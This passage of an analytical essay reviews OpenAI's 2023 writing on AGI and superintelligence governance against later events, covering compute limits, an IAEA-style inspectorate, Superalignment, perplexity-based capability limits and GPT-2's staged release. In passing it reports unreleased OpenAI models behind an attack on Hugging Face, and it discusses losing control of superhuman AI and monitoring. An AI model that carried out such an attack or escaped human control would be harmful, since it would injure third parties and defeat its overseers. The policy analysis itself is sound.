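The company was more careful in August, when its Astra model approached the critical level in hacking. It paused some training and testing, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The framework didn't specify the safeguards for a model at that level. OpenAI had meant to add them before any model got there, but had to work them out with Astra already in development.

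OpenAI adopted a second set of rules in May 2026 to comply with European rules and with SB 53, California's AI safety law. The state can penalise the company for breaking these, but Not For Private Gain considers them weaker than the Preparedness Framework. Under that framework, OpenAI works with outsiders to test its models and safeguards, while under the newer rules it "may" seek their input. Both sets are OpenAI's own, so a rival can set different limits, and the problem of a race remains as it was in 2023.

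Finally, OpenAI thought it important that "major world governments have insight about training runs above a certain scale". President Biden came close to requiring this in October 2023, when he ordered companies to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ calculations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union still requires developers to notify it of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

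In the United States, governments now see models mainly when companies choose to show them. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it would let the government review its models before release, under an executive order that *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) describes as voluntary. The company also has testing partnerships with American and British government institutes, and OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits them with concrete improvements to its systems. These arrangements let officials examine finished models, but a government that wants warning of a dangerous training run needs to know about it while it is happening.

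Companies may also be less frank with a government centre for AI safety if they expect politicians to see what they disclose. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that staff at the American centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were informally reporting to a White House office.

### The profit cap and the non-profit

The post also described two safeguards that OpenAI already had. One was the cap on investors' returns, which OpenAI said kept it from having an incentive to "capture value without bound" and release something catastrophically dangerous in the process.

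That safeguard ended in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with no cap on investors' returns. OpenAI also added a notice to the post saying that its description of the company's structure was out of date. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares that were worth nearly $200 billion by September 2026.

The exchange leaves the non-profit better off if the company's value stays below the old caps on investors' returns, and worse off if it rises far above them. Suppose the caps would have limited investors' combined returns to $1 trillion, and the non-profit now owns a quarter of the company instead. If the company turns out to be worth $800 billion, the non-profit has $200 billion in shares, where under the caps it would have received nothing. If AGI makes the company worth $10 trillion, the non-profit has $2.5 trillion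 instead of $9 trillion. OpenAI gave up the caps when the company was worth far more than in 2019 and they were more likely to matter.

The other safeguard was the non-profit's control. In 2023 it could override any commercial interest and, OpenAI said, even cancel what the company owed its shareholders if safety required it. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The directors may consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety and security, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain called safety and security a narrow domain, but it is the one most relevant to the dangers in the 2023 post.

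The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had met no resistance. We don't know which models these were, or whether the committee heard about the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff.

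Most of the Foundation's directors have to oversee themselves, because nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, who reviewed a draft of the 2023 post and joined the Foundation's board in September 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation also planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year on areas such as curing diseases and the effects of AI on jobs, its chair wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026). The update does not mention the basic-income experiment that OpenAI had suggested in 2023.

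### Can a company speed up AI and still buy time?

Critics of the post repeated the old objection that OpenAI's releases reduce the time safety researchers have to work. Alexander made a rough estimate of the loss using forecasts from Metaculus. In early 2022, forecasters on the site expected superintelligence in about 2043, and a year later they expected it in 2031. If researchers need to solve alignment before then, they had lost 12 of their roughly 20 years. Alexander suspected that the forecast had moved too far, and OpenAI was not responsible for all of the change, but his argument holds if OpenAI was responsible for some of it.

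OpenAI replied in the post that people learn to live with AI by using it, and that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. There is good evidence of this for ordinary faults. OpenAI used data from ChatGPT and other earlier models to train GPT-4 to invent fewer facts, and GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor on one internal test of factual accuracy. OpenAI also made GPT-4 harder to trick into breaking its rules, with the help of records of how people had used earlier models.

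Alexander answered that this supports a much slower schedule than OpenAI's. A company that wanted society to learn from each system would not release the next one until people had adapted to the last and researchers had studied it thoroughly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch Bing's chatbot in February and released GPT-4 in March, before anyone had adapted to ChatGPT.

OpenAI spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4, partly because it worried about a race. It also asked expert forecasters how the launch would affect the pace of AI development. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the acceleration, and OpenAI reported this when it released the model without that further delay. Waiting six months was a real sacrifice for a company with competitors, but OpenAI knew that waiting longer would probably have helped.

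Soares doubted that gradual release would help at all with the most serious danger. He expected AI's abilities to jump sharply at some point, no matter how many weaker systems people had already used. He also pointed out that researchers can learn about a model without releasing it, for example by studying how it works inside, and thought they already had many years of such work to do. Altman responded to a comment about the balance between safety and capability research by adding a sentence saying that the "ratio of safety progress to capability progress" should increase. Nobody can tell whether that ratio has increased without a way to measure both kinds of progress.

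Altman made a better argument for hurrying in a footnote than in the main text. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to come soon and takeoff to be slow. If AGI came late, the world might have a large surplus of chips, known as a compute overhang. Developers could then run thousands of copies of the first AGI at once, and takeoff could be sudden. If AGI came soon, there would be fewer spare chips, and progress would have to wait for factories to make more.

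The argument is coherent but also convenient for a company that wants to move fast, and OpenAI weakens it by encouraging the world to make more chips. OpenAI could reply that chips already in use are not a surplus, but their owners could switch them within days from answering customers' questions to running copies of an AGI.

Alexander also considered the argument that a careful company should build a lead now and use it to be cautious later, when there are more dangerous systems to study. He thought the record contradicted this, because Google, Facebook and Anthropic had matched OpenAI's language models within months. He concluded that OpenAI had sped everyone up without gaining a lead it could use later. In 2026 the leading laboratories were still close in capability, and OpenAI paused some of its training only briefly that summer.

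The events of 2026 give more support to another argument Alexander discussed, that a frightening but limited accident might persuade people to act while there was still time. The Hugging Face attack had that effect to some extent. California's attorney general opened an investigation, OpenAI asked the state for stricter rules, including independent audits, and Altman made his pledge about outside evaluators. But the models that caused the alarm had not been released, so society can learn from unreleased systems if it hears about them. OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face made the attack public.

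## "Governance of superintelligence" (May 2023)

In February 2023 Altman had written mostly about what OpenAI itself would do, but on 22 May he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed rules for everyone who might build superintelligence. They opened with the only dated forecast that OpenAI's leaders made jointly in the four texts. They called it "conceivable" that within ten years, by May 2033, AI systems would be more skilled than experts in most domains and match the "productive activity" of one of the largest corporations of 2023.

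### Expert skill and a corporation's output

The first condition is about the quality of AI's work, and the second is about the quantity. A program that beat every specialist but took a month to answer each question would meet only the first. In practice, meeting the first would probably lead to meeting the second, because a developer that has trained one expert system can run as many copies as its chips can support.

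By December 2026, with nearly six and a half years left, AI had met the first condition in parts of mathematics and legal research, but not in longer legal tasks or factory work. The signatories didn't specify whether "domains" meant fields of knowledge or all kinds of work, or whether the test was a single question or a whole job. Whether AI is close to passing experts in "most" domains depends on both.

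The second condition is even looser. Walmart, one of the largest corporations of 2023, employed about 2.1 million people. If 80 million people each get one hour of useful work a week from AI, that is as many hours as two million employees work in a 40-hour week. ChatGPT alone has far more than 80 million users, so AI may already have met the condition if work that people direct counts.

The signatories probably meant something more independent. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said that superintelligence would at some point run a major company better than any executive could, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). No AI system was running a company of Walmart's size by the end of 2026.

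Some readers in 2023 thought the comparison with a corporation was far too tame. One suspected that the signatories really expected something like thousands of years of progress at today's rate, but had toned it down to be taken seriously. An OpenAI employee who had given feedback on the post replied that most people would already find it crazy to think computers could soon match a large corporation. The employee added that OpenAI was not playing down its product, since it had compared it to nuclear weapons.

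That is a fair answer to the criticism about danger, since the post mentions existential risk in its first few sentences. The critics have a better case about scale, because a corporation's output is fixed, while AI at that level might also speed up its own development, as Altman had noted in February.

The forecast is also more modest than the post's title. Superintelligence was supposed to be far more capable than AGI, but AI that exceeds experts in most domains is not much more capable than AGI as the Charter defines it. The signatories therefore did not quite say that superintelligence might arrive by 2033.

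Six weeks later, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, wrote that superintelligence "seems far off now" but that "we believe it could arrive this decade". They were describing a more capable system than the May post had, and an earlier date, since the decade ends in 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts. But "could" is no stronger than the May post's "conceivable", and they explained in a footnote that they had chosen to aim at superintelligence because they were so unsure how fast the technology would develop. Only Sutskever signed both texts, so the difference may reflect who was writing and doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI had changed their mind.

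Altman later made bolder predictions in New Delhi. He said that on the current trajectory, early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, which would mean around 2028. He also thought that by the end of 2028, data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do.

### A speed limit for AI

OpenAI's first proposal was that the leading developers should coordinate. Major governments could set up a single project that many existing efforts would join, or developers could agree to limit the growth of AI capability at the frontier to "a certain rate per year". A joint project would leave nobody to race against, but it would concentrate a great deal of power, which OpenAI had promised in its Charter to avoid. A limit on capability growth would keep the developers separate.

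In February OpenAI had suggested limiting the growth of compute. A limit on capability is closer to what matters, because developers keep learning to get more out of the same chips. If their methods become twice as efficient every year, developers who agree to no more than double their compute each year can still train models as though they had quadrupled it. After five years, their effective compute would have grown 1,024-fold, although the agreement seemed to allow only 32-fold growth.

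Unlike chips, which can be counted, capability had no agreed unit of measurement. "Governance of superintelligence" proposed neither a unit nor a rate, so in 2023 no developer could have started applying its proposed limit on capability growth. A developer also has to train a model at least partly to find out how capable it is, and might exceed the limit by accident.

### An inspectorate like the IAEA

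The second proposal was an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI thought the world was "likely to eventually need" something similar for superintelligence.

The new authority would inspect AI systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. It could also restrict how widely they deployed a system and set the level of security they needed. This would make it more powerful than the IAEA, which cannot order a country to shut down a reactor and has to refer serious violations to the UN Security Council. OpenAI wanted it to deal only with existential risk and to leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. That would make agreement easier, since governments that disagree about censorship may still want to avoid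 a catastrophe.

OpenAI expected an international authority to develop in stages. Companies would first adopt some of the rules voluntarily, and then individual countries would impose them. By December 2026 both had begun to happen, but no such authority existed.

The authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. A compute threshold is practical because large training runs are hard to hide. Training a language model takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token it reads. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations, slightly more than the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Training it would take almost three months on 40,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second.

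Those chips and their cooling would draw about 50 or 60 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. Inspectors could look for signs of such a project in chip sales and electricity use before the model was finished. This is why OpenAI wrote that tracking compute and energy "could go a long way". Inspectors would still have to test the model itself, because compute is only a rough guide to a model's abilities.

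A fixed threshold would soon be too high. If training methods become twice as efficient every year, then five years later a developer can build the same model with 1/32 of the compute. The authority would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each time it would have more developers to watch.

The comparison with nuclear inspection works better for chips than for the models trained on them. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a small number of very expensive plants. A trained model is a file, and a thief could copy it within hours, leaving no physical material for inspectors to count. Power-station fuel also can't be used in a bomb without much more enrichment, whereas the same model might be used to design both medicines and poisons.

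Determined governments have evaded the IAEA's controls even on uranium. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The world survived those failures, but it might not survive a similar failure to control superintelligence if the technology is as dangerous as OpenAI thought.

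### Why weaker systems were exempt

OpenAI wanted companies and open-source projects below the threshold to be free of licences and audits. It considered the risks of existing systems similar to those of other internet technologies and did not want to "water down the focus" on much more powerful ones. A good practical argument for this is that an authority with 50 inspectors can examine five large projects thoroughly, but would have very little time for each if it also had to examine 5,000 chatbots.

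The exemption also covered everything OpenAI sold. GPT-4 and ChatGPT would need no new regulation, and the strict rules would apply to systems that nobody had built. A company that wanted to look responsible without harming its business might have proposed the same thing.

However, the exemption would have helped OpenAI's smaller competitors too, and a company trying to keep newcomers out of the market would have wanted them to need licences. OpenAI could also expect to be among the first to cross the threshold. The 2023 proposal doesn't settle OpenAI's motives, and the company's requests once its own models became dangerous are better evidence of them.

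### The argument that nobody can stop it

The signatories acknowledged that, given the risks, people might wonder why OpenAI was building this technology. They expected it to lead to a much better world, and they thought stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They argued that the benefits were enormous, the cost of building superintelligence was falling every year, and more and more organisations were trying to build it. Stopping them all would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might not work.

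If a dangerous system cost $1 billion to train today and the cost halved every year, it would cost about $1 million in ten years, and thousands of companies and universities could afford it. To enforce a ban, someone would have to watch all of them.

This is a strong argument against a permanent ban but a weaker one against a pause of a few years. While training costs $1 billion, only a few organisations can pay for it, and the authority that OpenAI had just proposed would already be inspecting them. If inspectors can check that nobody exceeds an agreed rate of growth, they can also check for a rate of zero. Developers would have more reason to cheat under a ban, but a tight limit on growth would tempt them too.

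Falling costs are as much a problem for OpenAI's own proposal as for a ban. If inspectors could not find a $1 million project to stop it, they could not find it to enforce safety standards either. OpenAI's proposed authority has to work long enough for someone to make superintelligence safe before it becomes cheap to build, and that depends on the third proposal.

### Superalignment

The third proposal was technical research on how to make a superintelligence safe. The May post covers this in only two sentences and calls it an open question. In July OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Leike, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems.

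OpenAI expected the usual training on people's judgements to fail with superintelligence, because people can't reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than them. It planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher, then run it on vast amounts of compute to align more capable systems.

To get that far, the team would use AI to help people evaluate other AI systems. It would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. Critics objected that an automated researcher would have to be close to AGI, which would let OpenAI describe almost any progress toward AGI as safety work.

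OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over those four years. The promise did not cover compute that OpenAI secured later. If the company's supply tripled every year, the pledged compute would be less than 1% of the total after three years.

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work said that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One of them said that nobody had explained how to calculate the figure, which could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and nearly everything in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

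In May 2024, less than 11 months into the four years, Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. The team had published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Altman and Brockman answered with a safety plan that relied more on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theories about future ones.

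Committing 20% of the company's compute was a large promise and seems like good evidence that OpenAI's leaders took "this decade" seriously, but the team's shortage of compute weakens that evidence, at least for the executives who controlled the chips. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023. But one said it had been a problem from the start, so the quarrel can't fully explain it.

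### From light regulation to mandatory rules

OpenAI kept the exemption for existing systems as those systems improved. In *AI progress and recommendations*, published on 6 November 2025, it wrote that AI "at around today's capability levels" should face minimal new regulation and certainly not different rules in 50 states. In the same post, it judged its systems to be "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". The systems it wanted to exempt in 2023 could do far less. An exemption for "today's" systems will never expire if companies extend it to each new model.

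In 2025, OpenAI doubted that ordinary regulation could do much about superintelligence. It suggested that the executive branches and safety institutes of several countries work together, especially on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. It also wanted the leading laboratories to agree on safety principles and on ways to reduce racing. It asked whether the whole field should slow down as AI came closer to improving itself. It did not propose an international inspectorate.

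Critics still suspected OpenAI's motives in April 2026, when the company published its paper on industrial policy. Fortune (2026) reported that some described the paper's ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called on Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements for the few laboratories building the most capable systems. The rules proposed in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) included independent assessments and incident reporting, and would clearly cover OpenAI's current models. Lehane still wanted to exempt start-ups and other small developers, as OpenAI had in 2023. Lehane also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse, and attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities.

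This counts against the simplest charge of self-interest, because OpenAI did ask for rules when its own models approached the threshold. But it asked two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when some regulation was probably coming anyway. The company also had something to gain, since in its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) wanted a comprehensive federal law to override state laws on the same risks.

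### What became of the international authority

In New Delhi in February 2026, Altman mentioned the IAEA again, saying that the world might need something like it to coordinate AI, with the ability to respond quickly as circumstances change. OpenAI's June policy agenda was less ambitious, listing international bodies among the ideas that policymakers should begin to consider for the future. Five days later, in "Built for broad benefit", OpenAI wrote that it had "long believed" in an eventual international organisation, whose goals should include making it possible to slow frontier development when needed. That claim of consistency is mostly fair, apart from the omission in November 2025, since OpenAI had proposed both an authority and a speed limit in 2023.

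In July Altman proposed a different arrangement in the Financial Times, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The United States would lead a forum that set standards and assessed risks, and countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology. This is closer to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty than the 2023 proposal was. Under the treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections are supposed to get help with peaceful nuclear power. The 2023 post offered countries nothing in return for accepting inspections except a lower risk of disaster. But a forum led by the United States may not appeal to China, which has its own AI industry and less need for American models.

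Later in July, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories who asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Mitchell (2026) reported in *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears* that Pachocki wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce shared safety thresholds.

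### A unit for the speed limit

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed a way to measure progress, which the 2023 speed limit had lacked. He suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next, so a lower score is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69, using natural logarithms.

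Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he didn't know what they would be. He proposed that developers agree on a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

The scores are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose one model splits a passage into 130 tokens with an average score of 0.90, for a total of 117. Another model predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 195 tokens, so its average is 0.60, and it seems to have passed a limit that the first model is far from reaching. Companies could correct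 for this by dividing the total by the number of characters, but they would also have to test their models on the same text and make sure that no model had seen it in training.

Perplexity also misses whatever a model learns after its initial training on text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) pointed out that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason before they answer, so a limit based only on perplexity would have allowed almost all of it. The blog still considered perplexity a useful measure, partly because scores had begun to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. It also quoted a METR employee, speaking personally, who preferred perplexity to compute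 because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

### "People must remain in control of the future"

Altman and Brockman adopted Pachocki's measure eight days later. They published "People must remain in control of the future" on ChatGPT's fourth anniversary. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, noted that this was a few hours after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training the company's next model. Sutskever, the third signatory in 2023, had left OpenAI two and a half years earlier.

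The idea of limiting capability at the frontier by agreement dates from 2023, but the form of the limit had changed.

| | May 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the limit applies to | How fast AI capability grows each year | How capable AI becomes relative to people |
| Measure | None given | Perplexity, alongside other evaluations |
| Condition for going further | None given | Evidence of sufficient safeguards, starting with whether people can monitor the model |
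| Who would enforce it | An international authority | Not specified |

Given enough time, AI can get arbitrarily far beyond people even if its rate of growth is limited. A limit set relative to people can prevent this, though it doesn't slow AI down until AI reaches the limit. In 2023 OpenAI wanted time to make superintelligence safe. By 2026 Altman and Brockman thought that kind of safety might not be enough, because even a perfectly aligned AI that was "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

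They would let the limits rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, thought this was a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism is fair if the laboratories decide when to raise the limits, but too harsh if someone independent does. The limits could also be very weak if people's abilities include what they can do with AI's help, because every better model would then justify a higher limit for the next one.

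Altman and Brockman did not want to stop AI development in general. OpenAI called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and praised competition for driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. That position is hard to reconcile with the 2023 proposal for a joint government project, which would have replaced much of the competition.

They were more willing than in 2023 to consider never building superintelligence if the alternative was losing control of it. "Governance of superintelligence" had argued that others would build it anyway unless there was global surveillance. If that is still true, OpenAI can keep its promise and people can still lose control to a system someone else built. The promise therefore needs enforcement, which was part of the 2023 plan but is now missing.

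*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay of the same day contained detailed proposals for legislation, while Altman and Brockman did not mention government involvement. OpenAI probably still wanted governments involved, since Lehane had asked Congress for mandatory rules 12 weeks earlier and Altman had called for shared standards at the UN Security Council in September, as Constantin reported. But outsiders could not even check OpenAI's published perplexity scores, because the company had measured them on internal code.

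## What was already in writing before ChatGPT's release

Altman called on governments to regulate superhuman AI in March 2015, eight years before "Governance of superintelligence" and nine months before OpenAI's launch. Most of the main ideas in the two 2023 posts are similarly old. ChatGPT's success gave OpenAI new reasons to talk about danger and regulation, such as reassuring politicians, but those reasons can't explain what its leaders had already written when few people had heard of the company.

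### Altman's warnings of 2015

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a post on his personal blog, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was a more certain danger but unlikely to kill everybody. He didn't expect the machine to be malicious, but thought it might take resources that people were using. He compared this to washing our hands, which kills bacteria we have nothing against.

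He was already thinking about takeoff. He thought self-improving software could speed up its own progress, so development might look slow "and then all of a sudden go vertical", though it might also be too gradual for people to notice. OpenAI made a similar point in 2023, when it warned that even a slow takeoff would probably end quickly. He thought it was difficult to have strong opinions on whether such machines were ten or a hundred years away.

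In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman guessed that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably still decades away" but wanted every government to regulate its development. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) covered the post in the first week of March, and its headline suggests he was not the first to call for regulation. Altman wanted governments to look for groups that might be training such a system. He proposed that companies regularly show regulators what their systems could do, without having to explain how they had built them. Past a certain point, developers would have to work on computers with no network connection, let outsiders review parts of their code, and get a person's approval for each round of self-improvement. He doubted that these precautions would stop anything except accidental errors.

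Altman's 2015 proposals already outlined the inspections, outside checks and special rules for the most advanced systems that OpenAI proposed in 2023. They also aimed to avoid burdening everyone else, since Altman wanted rules that would slow innovation as little as possible. The biggest difference is that in 2015 each country would have regulated its own developers. Altman also suggested requiring the first superhuman machine to watch for others like it and otherwise do nothing, an idea OpenAI did not revive in 2023.

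That June, Altman told a conference that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reproduced the remark, along with Altman's suggestion that President Obama commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. The remark about the end of the world was a joke, so it is weaker evidence of what Altman believed than two long posts that he had asked several people, including Dario Amodei, to check.

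### How AGI became the goal

OpenAI launched in December 2015 with the stated purpose of advancing "digital intelligence", which it wanted to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quoted that statement within days and answered it with a parable in which the authorities send every household instructions for building an atomic weapon, so that no one country can monopolise them. In November 2016 Greg Brockman told a Senate subcommittee (*Statement of Greg Brockman*) that the mission was to build "safe, advanced AI technology" and to make sure that everyone benefited. He did not use the term AGI, and he reminded the senators that advanced AI had seemed just around the corner for decades.

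AGI had become OpenAI's goal by about 2017, when OpenAI called it the most significant technology that humans will ever create on its mission page. OpenAI also wrote there that it expected to need formal processes for keeping some technology private for safety reasons, so the 2018 Charter's forecast about publishing less was not new. The page included a commitment to "not keep information private for private benefit". OpenAI no longer kept to this in March 2023, when it withheld the details of GPT-4 and gave competition as one of its reasons.

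The leaders' writing about timing changed in 2018, after Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI measured the compute used in the largest training runs. In *AI and compute* (2018), they reported that this compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a more than 300,000-fold increase. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold increase. Amodei and his colleagues thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon stop, and wanted people to prepare for systems "far outside today's capabilities".

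A month later, in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Brockman used the trend to argue before two House subcommittees that AGI might come sooner than most people expected. He said that compute could keep growing substantially for at least five more years, and asked whether this and better algorithms would be enough to produce AGI. "We don't know the answer to this question yet", he wrote, and said it seemed unwise to be too confident in either direction. The Charter, published two months earlier, had said only that the timeline was uncertain. Brockman was now taking the possibility of AGI in the 2020s seriously, though he gave no odds.

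Garfinkel pointed out in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the same measurements can support the opposite conclusion. If the advances since 2012 had required a 300,000-fold increase in compute, progress might slow once developers could no longer afford such increases. Amodei's team estimated that the largest training runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, and that the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. If a training run in 2018 used $5 million worth of chips and the cost rose tenfold every year, the cost would pass $1 trillion after a little over five years, in the second half of 2023. At that rate of growth, cheaper chips would not postpone the date by much.

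Brockman also told Congress that AGI might produce as much value as 100 Microsofts. In March 2019, he and Sutskever compared AGI to "a hyper-effective company", with correspondingly large benefits and risks. In 2023, the two of them and Altman made a similar but smaller comparison, likening future AI to one of today's largest corporations.

### GPT-2 and the origin of iterative deployment

OpenAI arrived at iterative deployment through an argument about whether to publish a single model. In June 2018, Brockman told a House hearing that AI researchers shared nearly all their core work and that discussion of what might be too powerful to share was only starting, according to the hearing transcript. Eight months later, OpenAI had to decide whether one of its own models was too powerful to share.

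OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full model, its training data and its training code. It published a smaller version with 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size. It feared that people would use the full model to impersonate others or to mass-produce fake news, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI was not sure that withholding the model was right, and it knew that other groups could build the same thing. It hoped to give researchers time to discuss what they should publish.

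The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who worked on language had reacted mostly negatively. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to get press attention.

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again within six months, and announced no plan to publish the larger versions in steps. In May it began what it called a "staged release", in which it would publish a family of models gradually so that people had time to study each one and discuss its effects before the next. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August. Synced (2019) reported the release of the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November.

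In August, OpenAI described a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers found articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. By November, Cornell had scored the models' credibility out of ten, giving the May version 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the last increase was small, OpenAI became more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the model, but admitted that it could not know of every threat.

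OpenAI also learned how difficult it is to detect machine-written text. Its detector caught about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's output, but a detector that accurate can still be wrong about most of the articles it flags. Suppose that 100 in every 10,000 articles come from GPT-2, and that a detector is right 95% of the time about both fake and real articles. It flags 95 of the 100 fakes and also 495 of the 9,900 real articles, so about five out of six flagged articles are real. With an accuracy of 99.9%, about 100 of the 110 flagged articles would be fakes. OpenAI said that a working detector would probably need to be that accurate.

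By the autumn, though, withholding the model offered little protection. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. Larger models were publicly available from August. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the developers of "future powerful models" an example of a complete staged release. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues described the experience for OpenAI in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). MIT Technology Review reported that they considered both the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating.

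The partnerships complicate the case for releasing models to learn about them. Four universities and institutes studied the full GPT-2 while it was still private, and much of what OpenAI learned came from them. That supports Nate Soares's later objection that researchers can learn a lot about a model without publishing it. Releasing the smaller versions publicly added evidence about how people would use them, and those uses were mostly harmless.

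Staged release also differs from the policy OpenAI described in 2023. With GPT-2, the company already had the strongest version and knew what each stage would bring. Anyone who downloaded a model could keep it, so OpenAI couldn't reverse any stage. Under iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a new and stronger system each time, so it knows less about what the next release will bring. It usually runs these systems on its own servers, where it can watch how people use them and withdraw them if necessary.

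OpenAI had made most of that change before it released ChatGPT. In March 2022, in a post on the misuse of language models, the company said that deploying them had taught it far more about safety than research alone could have. A month later, Altman introduced the image generator DALL·E 2 to a limited group first, partly to give people time to adapt, and wrote that "we are believers in incremental deployment strategies". OpenAI had therefore published both main arguments for iterative deployment, that the company learns and that society adapts, nearly eight months before ChatGPT's release.

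In 2026, Altman said the worry about GPT-2 had been misplaced, and he was probably right. The full model was publicly available from November 2019, but the flood of fabricated text that OpenAI had feared from it did not follow. His judgment doesn't extend to later models, however, and in 2019 OpenAI had said GPT-2 might be only the beginning of a concern that would grow.

### Two definitions of AGI

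OpenAI changed its description of AGI several times between the Charter and the 2023 posts. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Eleven months later, Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" instead, which is a weaker requirement because a system can be automated without being autonomous. When it announced Microsoft's investment in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) no longer mentioned work and described a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level" and would master more fields than any one person. By February 2023, AGI meant systems that are "generally smarter than humans".

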